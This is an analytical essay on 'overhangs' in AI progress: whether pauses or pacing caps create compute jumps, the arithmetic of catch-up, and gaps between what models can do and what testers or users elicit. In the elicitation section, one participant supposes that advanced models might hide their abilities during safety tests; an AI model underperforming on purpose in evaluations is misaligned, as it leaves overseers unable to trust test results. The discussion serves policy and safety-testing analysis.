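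A metric can also leave out the source of the acceleration entirely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before developers train it further. Because this loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems, that training could raise a model's index score a lot without changing its position on the loss curve. High index scores do not guarantee usefulness either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard for an employee.

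### Above the line

Rapid growth can look like an overhang being used up. On September 1, 2026, the best score in Epoch AI's data was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, while the trend had risen to 165.2. Measured against the trend, the overhang was 2.7 points, or about ten weeks of progress. By mid-November, the best score was six points above the trend.

However, nobody had paused AI development that summer. A shortfall like this is normal because the trend rises every day, while the record rises only when a developer releases a better model. Catching up with the trend also explains only 2.7 of the points gained. The other six took the record above the trend, so they cannot have come from an overhang measured against it.

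They could have come from an overhang measured against something else, such as methods that developers already had but were not fully using. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested something like this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. Nostalgebraist argued that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's and that Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later. If so, it spent about a year below what a rival's methods could achieve.

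Another explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If research has sped up, the old trend line is out of date, and the new scores need not have come from unused potential.

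The pattern over time can help separate these explanations. A stock of unused potential runs out, so progress that draws on it should jump and then slow down, as land speed records did after 1965. The first reasoning model in Epoch AI's series scored about four points above the older trend, which could be a jump of this kind. But progress then continued at more than twice the old rate for nearly two years, which looks more like a lasting change in speed, unless the stock was very large. A direct test would give a model from before September 2024 the later reasoning training and measure how much it improves on the same hardware.

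## Does a pause create an overhang, and compared with what?

Someone who warns that pausing AI development would create an overhang is usually comparing a world with the pause to one without it. The world without a pause differs from a trend line because it includes shortages and setbacks that would have happened anyway, which a line through past data can't predict. Besides holding AI below that line, a pause could change how far AI can advance afterwards, because companies may order fewer chips, fund less research and hire fewer people.

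Suppose the largest training run has been growing fourfold a year, so the trend predicts one 64 times larger in three years. Suppose also that a chip shortage would have limited it to 30 times its current size even without a pause. If developers pause for three years and can then quickly reach 20 times the current size, they are 0.5 orders of magnitude below the trend but 0.2 below the size they would have reached without the pause. The pause caused only the 0.2 gap, which nobody can measure directly because nobody can observe how large the runs would have become without it.

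### The case against pausing

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people time to see what the systems do, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are still fairly low. It adds that a slower takeoff, meaning slower progress from the first AGI to much more powerful systems, is easier to make safe.

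The argument against pausing also assumes that if governments ban only the largest training runs, chipmakers will keep making better chips and researchers will keep finding better algorithms. When the ban ends, every developer can use these improvements at once. AI then jumps well past anything people have studied, and nobody has had any practice with the models in between. On this view, even a six-month pause does harm, because it hardly slows chips or algorithms and so replaces six months of gradual progress with a jump of about the same size.

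Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists an overhang among more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, which no government could control. The paper considers only the interests of people alive now, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In its models, the best strategy is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

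Bostrom lists the overhang as a danger but leaves it out of his basic formula, in which the risk of catastrophe simply falls as safety research continues. If that research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, a three-year delay reduces it by 27 percent. A jump at the end of the delay would cancel this benefit if it made catastrophe about 1.4 times as likely as it would otherwise be. An effect of that size isn't absurdly large, so leaving out the overhang could matter. It matters less for the late, short pause that Bostrom prefers. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers who make up all the growth they missed during a three-month pause will train with only 1.4 times as much compute as before it.

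*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives a fuller version of OpenAI's case, though its two writers had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and didn't fully accept the argument. They concede that a slow takeoff many years from now would be better than one soon. But they argue that a slow takeoff is more likely if it starts soon, partly because there are still few leading developers to coordinate and partly because a moratorium on large training runs would increase the compute overhang. They conclude that the leading developer might do well to use up any existing overhang, accepting an earlier AGI in return for steadier progress. A commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, since the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology.

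### What did Altman mean by "less of a compute overhang"?

In Sam Altman's version of the argument, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a shorter time until AGI will probably lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

One reader thought this was backwards, because a very early AGI would leave developers with plenty of room to scale up. Another thought Altman meant a delay. If people stopped working on AGI for ten years, computers would improve so much that AGI could probably run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader agreed that the argument made sense on this reading, but still found the wording confusing. AGI could be ten years away because people need ten years of work to build it, or because they stop for ten years and then build it almost immediately.

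The two readings differ over whether a short timeline is something developers choose or something they discover. Suppose a developer can afford a training run of 10^27 FLOP today and one of 10^28 in five years. If AGI takes 10^27 FLOP, building it today leaves no room for a larger run, while waiting five years leaves room for one ten times larger. Choosing to hurry reduces the overhang, as Altman argued. But suppose the developer discovers that AGI takes only 10^25 FLOP and will arrive this year. The timeline is also short, but the developer could immediately follow the first AGI with a training run 100 times larger. Altman's claim is reasonable as advice about when to build AGI, provided that hardware keeps improving in the meantime, but it doesn't imply that an AGI that arrives early will have little room to grow.

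Garrison Lovely, in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024), used the claim to criticize Altman, who was then trying to raise money to increase the supply of chips. Altman's argument from a year earlier implies that more compute makes the transition to AGI more dangerous. Altman could answer that unused chips don't accumulate if developers use them as soon as they arrive, but this addresses only the overhang before AGI, not the one after it.

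### Full catch-up and mere resumption

In his essay for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman described two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress has an underlying curve, and developers return to it as soon as the pause ends. In the other, they start again from where they stopped and continue at the old rate, so a three-year pause delays everything by three years. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

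One formula covers both models and everything in between. If compute would have grown by a factor of g each year, the pause lasts T years, and developers can quickly recover a share a of the growth they missed, then

jump = g^(aT)

Full catch-up means a = 1, and mere resumption means a = 0. The share applies to orders of magnitude, so recovering half of a 64-fold increase means growing eightfold, not 32-fold. With fourfold growth and a three-year pause, the results are:

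| Share recovered (a) | Jump after the pause | Jump in orders of magnitude | Compute relative to the world without a pause | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 times | 1.8 | Equal | None |
| 0.5 | 8 times | 0.9 | One eighth | 1.5 years |
| 0 | None | 0 | One sixty-fourth | 3 years |

In the top row, training runs would suddenly become 64 times larger after the pause, but they would be no larger than if nobody had paused. Both statements are correct, but an opponent of the pause can cite the first, which compares AI before and after the pause, while a supporter can cite the second, which compares worlds with and without a pause on the same date. AI is no more advanced in any row than it would have been without the pause, but the pause can make things worse by making AI advance more suddenly.

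The paused world would end up ahead only if *a* were greater than 1. That could happen if a ban on large training runs pushed researchers towards better methods than they would otherwise have found. Stein-Perlman considers a version of this, in which labs that can't train larger models concentrate on algorithms instead, and thinks it sounds very false. He doubts that researchers can switch easily between the two kinds of work, or that a lack of money is what limits the labs' work on algorithms.

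To find out which model is closer to the truth, he suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model from an equally large training run in 2018 would have been. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute was the main obstacle, and developers who suddenly got more could catch up quickly. If it would have been far weaker, developers also needed the methods and experience they gained after 2018, and a pause might keep them from making similar progress. He would also like evidence from history but doubts that any other technology is similar enough, and Heninger's search found only one partial match.

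The choice of model also affects what happens to a company that pauses alone. Under full catch-up, it loses no ground permanently because it returns to the curve as soon as it restarts. Under mere resumption, a company with a six-month lead loses it by pausing for six months. The more a company can catch up after pausing, the less of its lead it loses, so a large overhang makes a lost lead less likely, although people who oppose a pause sometimes warn of both. Both could still happen if a rival did something irreversible before the pause ended.

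### When is a jump worse than gradual progress?

The answer depends on when AI would have become dangerous. Suppose compute normally grows fourfold a year, the pause lasts three years, and developers then need six months to catch up completely. During those six months compute grows 128-fold, which is seven times the usual speed on a logarithmic scale.

If AI becomes dangerous at 256 times today's compute, it reaches that point in four years with or without the pause. Safety researchers have the same amount of time either way, but with the pause they spend three of the four years working with today's models. If they learn more from better models, the pause makes things worse.

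Now suppose AI becomes dangerous at 16 times today's compute. Without a pause that takes two years. With one, it takes three years and about three and a half months. The pause has bought more than a year, but researchers now have only three and a half months with models better than today's, not two years. If a year with the better models is worth v times as much as a year with today's, the two worlds are equally good when

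3 + 0.29v = 2v

or v = 1.75. The pause is better if v is lower than that and worse if it is higher.

In *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023 and published later, the LessWrong user RobertM points out that a pause gains time if AI would otherwise have become dangerous before the pause ended. RobertM also thinks the burden of proof should fall on people who claim that a side effect of pausing outweighs its main effect, delay.

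A commenter on the short-timelines post thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, the work of getting AI to do what people intend, as time before it, which would make v ten. Another commenter there guessed that algorithms and hardware contribute about equally to progress, so that a pause trades "6 months now for 3 months later". This is the middle row of the table, where half of the missed growth is recovered, and the trade is worthwhile if the later months are less than twice as valuable. If v is ten, the pause is not worthwhile in that case or in either of the cases above. It would be worthwhile only if growth did little more than resume afterward.

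RobertM answers that overhangs take time to use up. People who value the final period so highly usually expect it to be short, perhaps a couple of years. A pause would substantially shorten that period only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most, and RobertM doubts that they could. If they took two years, the final period would be about as long as without a pause.

### Auditing a 32,000-fold jump

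A commenter under RobertM's essay tried to calculate how large the jump would be after a three-year pause. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card, was four times better at running models than its predecessor. If NVIDIA released three more generations during the pause, the same money would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute. The commenter said that algorithms had historically improved faster than hardware and gave them a factor of 64 as well. Spending on the largest training runs had been tripling every year, so the commenter assumed a more cautious doubling, or a factor of 8 over three years. Multiplying the three factors gives

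64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768

The factor for chips is too high. NVIDIA has usually released a new generation of gaming cards about every two years, so three generations would take six years. Three years would bring one and a half generations, or a factor of 8, which makes the jump 4,096-fold. Even the lower figure holds only if each new card costs the same as the last and improves as much at training models as at running them.

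The factor for algorithms is less clearly wrong. A 64-fold gain over three years is fourfold a year, well inside Ho's range of twofold to fiftyfold. Chips and spending together now contribute another factor of 64, also fourfold a year, which is close to the growth of 4 to 5 times a year that Epoch AI found for the largest models. Multiplying the two factors gives 4,096, a fairly sensible estimate of how much effective compute would grow in three ordinary years.

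But that means it doesn't measure anything the pause adds. The commenter's three factors would also have grown without a pause, and AI would have reached the same level on the same date. The commenter's main point was that a sudden change of this size is risky, which is a reasonable worry. But the worry depends on all three factors growing at full speed during the pause and on developers being able to use everything at once when it ends.

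The table compares the corrected estimate with two made-up cases in which the pause slows some of the inputs.

| What happens during the three years | Chips | Algorithms | Spending | Jump | Share recovered (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows down | 8 | 64 | 8 | 4,096 times | 1 |
| Chips improve as usual, algorithms at half speed, and budgets stay the same | 8 | 8 | 1 | 64 times | 0.5 |
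| Chips improve at half speed, and algorithms and budgets stay the same | 2.8 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 times | 0.13 |

I expect a pause would hold back spending more than the other factors, because a developer would have no earnings from a new model to justify a budget eight times larger.

### Would chips and research keep improving?

RobertM mainly argues that a pause would reduce demand for every input to AI progress. Companies would invest less in designing and making chips, in research, and in the software and other infrastructure for large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. If a pause slowed only one input, RobertM would be much less surprised to see a jump afterwards.

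Many of the steps also have to happen in order. A developer that wants to train a much larger model may have to build the data centre first, then get the software to work at the new scale, and only then discover what goes wrong in training. Extra money can't always make these steps happen at the same time, so using up the overhang after a pause may take almost as long as the same progress would have taken without the pause.

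Stein-Perlman adds several feedback loops that a pause would weaken. Better AI tools speed up research, successful models bring in revenue and attract talented researchers, and chatbot users generate training data. If developers stop both training and releasing models, they lose most of these benefits. If they stop only training, they keep some of the revenue and data, and the overhang is likely to be larger.

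RobertM considered the chip shortage of 2023 strong evidence against a jump. This puzzled the commenter behind the 32,000-fold estimate, since a shortage might suggest that chips would pile up during a pause. RobertM replied that NVIDIA had been cautious about expanding even in a boom, and might be more cautious still if its largest customers suddenly bought much less. The commenter suggested other reasons for the shortage: factories take time to build however strong demand is, and a company with little competition may limit supply to keep prices high. The commenter added that NVIDIA sold chips for video games long before anyone trained large language models, and that people would still need chips to run existing models.

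Other readers thought RobertM had exaggerated how quickly the inputs would respond. One argued that existing commitments would keep hardware research going for a few years, and that a pause would discourage people from entering the field only if it had lasted perhaps five years and the world expected it to continue. Another agreed with RobertM about a thorough pause on AI research, but thought a ban on only the largest training runs would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem. New companies might have more reason to invest, since they could catch up with the leaders before the ban ended.

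This last reader seems to have found the main source of the disagreement. RobertM's argument applies well to a broad pause that cuts demand for chips and research. It applies less well to a cap on the largest runs, because developers could use the same chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments. They would still get no practice at larger scales, though, so 90 percent is probably too high.

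### How a pause ends

A pause that ends slowly enough produces no jump, but Stein-Perlman lists several ways a cap on training compute could end suddenly. It might expire without renewal, or end when developers meet a condition written into it. A court might strike it down. A government might repeal it because attitudes to AI had changed, or because a rival country had made a frightening advance. Companies might also evade it, which gets easier as chips improve. A government monitoring every run above 10^26 FLOP has few organisations to watch while such runs are very expensive, but many more once they are cheap.

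He would rather have a ceiling that rises gradually than one that simply ends. Suppose the largest training run would grow fourfold a year without a pause, and a three-year pause has left it 64 times smaller than it would have been. If the government now lets the ceiling rise eightfold a year, developers gain a factor of two each year on the world without a pause and catch up in six years. On a logarithmic scale, the largest run never grows more than one and a half times as fast as usual. Progress in chips and algorithms may have created a large overhang, but the ceiling keeps anyone from using it quickly.

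A government can also slow AI without leaving compute unused. Stein-Perlman's examples are making compute more expensive and slowing the spread of ideas. One of RobertM's readers preferred to target chip factories, arguing that nobody could make up a five-year delay in opening a large factory as quickly as a delay in software. Supporters of a broad halt can reply to Bostrom that his overhang assumes hardware and algorithms keep improving. A halt that covered both would leave a much smaller overhang, but it would be harder to enforce, since governments would have to stop people from thinking of better algorithms as well as from building data centres.

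### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026 the debate moved from whether to pause AI to how fast it should advance, and people began to call this pacing. In late July or early August, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, then published several proposals.

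The simplest option is a temporary pause. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a government could enforce one by making companies use all their compute for inference. This would stop training but leave the chips in place, so a company could resume training as soon as the rule ended. The paper treats such a pause as a stopgap until the government has better rules.

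In November the group proposed a less drastic rule, a cap on how much of its compute a company can spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their example, a company without a cap spends 64 percent of its compute this way.

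Suppose this company's total compute triples during a year under the cap, as it would have without one, and the cap then ends overnight. The size of the overhang depends on what the company's research compute is compared with.

| Compute for research just after the cap ends, compared with | Ratio | Difference, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| The day before it ended | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| The day before it began | 3 | 0.5 |
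| The same day in a world without a cap | 1 | 0 |

The company can get its compute back overnight, but not the research it would have done during the year, so its models would still be less capable than they would have been without a cap. How quickly they caught up would depend on how much of that research the company could do in parallel.

A proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would create a different kind of overhang. He suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and not cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI. On December 2, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Companies would still have a reason to look for better algorithms, even if they couldn't yet use them to train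 a better model. Somebody could leak or steal those algorithms, or a company could break the agreement and return to something close to its original trend. The overhang would be somewhat smaller than under a general cap on capabilities, because companies could keep improving models after the first stage of training.

Larsen and colleagues observe that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang. A limit on perplexity builds up unused algorithms, and a cap on research compute leaves companies with compute they could switch back to research. A deployment lag makes companies wait before they use a new model, so they have a more capable model than the one in use. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), the LessWrong users elifland and romeo find caps about as good as lags or slightly better. Setting politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap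 slows research immediately and a lag has more of its effect later.

Larsen and colleagues support the perplexity limit anyway. They argue that an overhang makes a policy harmful overall only if the faster progress later does more damage than the delay does good. Developers may also never get to use the overhang, if the limits last or governments lift them gradually. Larsen and colleagues would like the limit much better if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms. Treating the overhang this way is more useful than treating it as an objection to every pause, because it lets people compare policies by what each one allows to accumulate.

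Other writers still reject pauses. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position, but is more open to pacing because it lets people choose the speed. In a passage quoted in Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. None of these reasons depends on an overhang, so showing that a pause would cause no jump wouldn't address them.

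Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Resuming slowly is also the way to avoid a jump. But if China were close behind, the slowest pace that kept the United States ahead might be very fast, and the country would have a strong reason to use whatever had built up during the pause.

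## Do the unused abilities of existing models count as an overhang?

A ban on training new models would leave people free to get more out of existing ones. A finished model's performance depends on the prompt, whether it can run code, and how much of its earlier work the software around it (called a scaffold or harness) lets it keep. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a finished model by improving these things or by training it a little further. The newsletter AI Snake Oil explained in 2023 that this is necessary because a model that has a capability may not display it in response to a particular prompt.

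The baseline here is the best use anyone could make of an existing model. That might include only techniques known today, or also those that people will discover over the next few years. Some writers instead compare what a model can do with what most customers do with it.

Suppose a model could help with 100 office tasks. Safety testers get it to complete 50, and typical customers get it to complete 20. It would complete 70 with the best technique known today and 90 with techniques that researchers find within three years.

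| Comparison | Ratio | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Who could close it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best known technique and the safety test | 1.4 | 0.15 | The testers, within days |
| Techniques of the next three years and the safety test | 1.8 | 0.26 | Nobody yet |
| Best known technique and typical customers | 3.5 | 0.54 | Millions of customers, probably over years |

The gap is largest in the last row because the actual state there is what customers do, while in the first two rows it is what testers find.

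### Alfour's warning and the replies

In 2025 Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open-source models at the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that people consistently underestimate what existing models can do. When OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew about most of the abilities people have since found in it. A developer could get all it can out of one model before starting on the next, but companies are racing, so they put far more work into building new models than into understanding old ones.

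Alfour worried mainly about safety policies that depend on red lines, where a company tests a model for a dangerous ability and acts if it finds one. If the testers are worse at elicitation than people will be a few years later, a model can pass the test and still have the ability. By the time a test finds it, the model may be well past the line. The developer can't take the model back if it has already published it for anyone to download.

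One critic guessed that this gap had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. The critic thought this had drawn out most of the abilities that are easy to reach, at least on the kinds of task the models practise. This might not hold for messier work, where results are hard to check. Even there, the critic thought testers could set a rough upper limit on a model's abilities by assuming that better elicitation would make it as good at messy tasks as it already is at the ones it has practised. Spending vastly more on inference might give people abilities that would otherwise arrive 6 to 12 months later, but the cost would make them somewhat impractical.

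The critic also couldn't tell whether Alfour meant a growing overhang or a moderate one that had always been there. Alfour replied that it had grown in some respects and shrunk in others, but that his main point was that it existed and people underestimated it. The difference matters to testers. If better elicitation always adds about six months' worth of progress, they can set their red lines six months early, but if the gap is growing, any fixed margin will eventually be too small.

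A second critic saw no substantial overhang and asked for a concrete example of a useful task that current models could do but nobody was getting them to do. Alfour instead listed methods, such as better prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding, and predicted that in three years people would know much better what to do with models, even if nobody could name an example yet. In the critic's experience, models failed because they weren't intelligent enough, for instance when answering questions about unfamiliar code with complicated logic. The critic added that a perfect prompt for one task often contains a lot of human work, so the model deserves less of the credit for the result.

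Alfour was defending two baselines at once, known techniques and unknown ones. The claim that an hour spent learning to write prompts still brings massive returns is about known techniques, and anyone could check it in an afternoon. The critics' arguments apply mostly to these techniques. Alfour's prediction about the next three years is about techniques nobody knows yet, so a critic's failure to think of an example is weak evidence against it.

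Even for those, the gap probably varies a lot between tasks. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Opus 4 scored 67 percent with just a command line and 74 percent with a more elaborate setup, so better software added little. But when Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, it blamed many of the mistakes on a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools. One participant guessed that people had put at least ten times as many hours into the software for Claude Code, a programming tool that earns Anthropic a lot of money, as into that for experiments like the shop.

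Another participant thought the gap might grow because today's elicitation methods would probably fail on sufficiently advanced models. Some of those models might hide their abilities, and testers could easily mistake this for ordinary failure. That would invalidate the first critic's upper limit, which assumes that performance on familiar tasks is a fair guide to a model's ability.

### Could an old model match a new one?

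One reader suggested a better question for Alfour. Could the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago perform at today's level with maximum elicitation? The answer can be expressed as a share of the progress between an old model and a new one:

share = (old model with today's techniques − old model as first tested) / (new model with today's techniques − old model as first tested)

If the old model scored 30 when it came out and now scores 50, and the new model scores 80, better elicitation accounts for 40 percent of the progress. A share close to 100 percent would support Alfour, because the old model would have had nearly all of the ability from the start, while a share close to zero would support the critics. Repeating the test with models of different ages would also show whether the gap is growing. Even a low share would not rule out techniques that nobody has found yet.

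Hardly anyone tries to fully elicit a model's abilities, because developers replace their best models every few months and it rarely makes sense to keep working on an old one. The tasks people care about also change every couple of years. One forecaster thinks the last models that researchers fully elicited were probably the BERT family, from 2018, which thousands of people spent years adapting to different tasks. The forecaster also argues that nobody can rule out that today's best models could automate 95 percent of AI research tasks, given a strong team, four years and a tenth of the compute used to pretrain them. A reader replied that researchers could get a fairly good idea of whether this is true by extrapolating trends, though it would take some effort.

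In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much models had gained from techniques that don't require expensive retraining. Most of the techniques they studied improved results on the relevant benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, so increases of that size take about one and two years. If algorithms also become ten times more efficient each year, which was Ho's central guess, equivalent gains take only about five and nine months. By that estimate, a single good technique might let a six-month-old model catch up on one benchmark, but an 18-month-old model would need several that worked well together.

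METR (2024) tested agents built on several versions of GPT-4, including the raw pretrained model, the first release and the June 2023 update. The software around the model mattered, since one agent performed very poorly until METR changed how it handled long outputs and commands that ran too long. But one of Alfour's critics pointed out that METR had gained much less from its work on this software than OpenAI had from further training.

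This supports the critics if elicitation means only prompts and software, but it supports Alfour if elicitation includes further training, because OpenAI got much more out of a model it had already pretrained. The critic accepted that the first reasoning models had revealed an overhang of this kind. But not every gain from further training can count. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining it, and a gain that takes as much compute as pretraining is hard to describe as an unused ability of the original model.

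### The same model at 70 and 100 percent

Newer evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a setup can make so much difference. The official software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead. These changes raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games and cut its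 output tokens to a sixth.

ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, then tested both kinds of setup on GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table also includes a result for Claude Opus 5 from *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* by Strands Agents, which offers an open-source toolkit for building AI agents.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference, in points |
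|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (with added tools) | 30.2% | 99.95% | 69.8 |

GPT-6 Astra's gains in the adapted setup aren't open to the objection from Alfour's critics, who had refused to count gains that come from spending enormous amounts on inference. The model's best adapted run cost about $19,000, less than the $26,000 for its best standard run. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent in the adapted setup, far more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard one.

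These scores also allow a rough version of the old-model test. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points from the two settings. Its original score was 86.6 points below GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent, so better elicitation accounts for 29 percent of the gap and the newer model for the rest. GPT-6 Astra's score comes from different games, but it is so close to the maximum that this probably matters little. The result supports the critics, although the models are only one generation apart and changing two settings falls well short of maximum elicitation.

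The result for Claude Opus 5 supports Alfour. Strands Agents' software let the model search a log of each game and write its own programs, and the model wrote 734 across 25 games. With this software, Opus 5 matched GPT-6 Astra's best run, though it had scored less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 25 games appear to be the public ones, which may be easier, and scores can't exceed 100 percent, so a tie there could hide a large difference in ability. ARC Prize also warns, about a similar setup, that the score reflects the model and its tools together. This warning matters less to a safety tester, since a criminal could give a model the same tools.

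Smaller models also provide some evidence. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first prize for progress on ARC-AGI-3, covering work up to the end of June, to Tufa Labs for a small open-source language model that played by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the standard setup. The competition had its own rules, so the comparison is loose.

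The gap in OpenAI's own scores was not hidden in the way Alfour feared, because OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Ordinary customers therefore had a better setup than the one used in the benchmark. ARC Prize chose its setup for a good reason, to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and it now publishes both scores. But a safety tester who relied on the standard score would have badly underestimated what customers could already do.

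### From hidden abilities to users' habits

In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what it could do. In the same passage, quoted by Willison (2023), he added that nobody knew the full extent of its possible misuses either. Alfour uses the term in the same sense. By the end of 2025 people were also using it for abilities that everyone knew about.

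The December 2025 LessWrong post *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* begins with a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who felt that he "could be 10X more powerful" as a programmer if he properly combined the tools of the past year. He called his failure to do so a "skill issue". The post compares this with the overhang that Andy Jones described in 2020. But Jones was writing about companies' ability to train much larger models, not about making better use of existing ones.

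A programmer could perhaps achieve a tenfold improvement within weeks, but remembering the limits of older models might stand in the way. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described looking for a memory leak by hand while a colleague asked Claude, which found and fixed it at the first attempt. He thought new graduates sometimes used the model best because they didn't remember what older models couldn't do. In 30 days he had added about 40,000 lines of code and removed 38,000, all written by Claude, though he had an obvious interest in promoting his product and many of the changes may have been small.

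Skill cannot explain all of the tenfold improvement. In an interview published that October, Karpathy said that the models were "not there" and that he mostly used them for autocomplete. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 between the two remarks. One reader recalled that a Claude model from ten months earlier had been barely usable, which suggests that much of what Karpathy was missing in December was new. Another reader had watched Claude write down the correct plan for a change to a program and then leave out the essential step until the reader nudged it. A more skilful user might have prevented the omission, but a model that needs such close supervision is also less capable.

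A third reader agreed that there was a coding overhang and gave the example of asking the model to review its own work, a known technique that many people neglect. This reader thought the larger obstacle was that companies had designed their ways of working for a world without AI agents and would take a long time to invent new ones.

### OpenAI's "capability overhang"

OpenAI adopted the term in January 2026, but three publications used it for different gaps. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) defined the capability overhang as the difference between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later, *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) defined it by how typical users use the tools. The same day, George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, defined it in *How countries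 can end the capability overhang* (2026) as the gap between people who take advantage of AI and everybody else. Because Osborne's gap is between groups of people, it would close if the heaviest users gave up AI, even if nobody else got more from it.

OpenAI measured the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber, a gap of 0.85 orders of magnitude. The heavy user used almost three times as many per message, so the rest of the gap, a factor of at least 2.3, comes from sending more messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber, or 1.2 orders of magnitude more.

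OpenAI concedes that this is an imperfect measure because it doesn't show the limit of what the tools can do. It doesn't reliably show whether customers are catching up, either. If every subscriber used twice as many tokens, the ratio would still be seven. If the heaviest users switched to the more expensive Pro plan, which OpenAI left out of the comparison, the ratio would fall even though the typical subscriber's usage hadn't changed.

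The heise online article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises OpenAI for treating more reasoning as a sign of productivity, since more reasoning isn't necessarily more useful. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which people who used advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose jobs suit AI would be likely both to use those features and to save time.

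People also disagree about who is to blame for the gap. In Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blames the way people use AI, saying that employees give it tasks that are either too small, such as web searches, or far too big. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that talk of a gap lets OpenAI avoid admitting that it has no clear product-market fit, meaning a product that enough people want. If Evans is right, part of the gap consists of things that customers have no good reason to do, and training customers would not close it.

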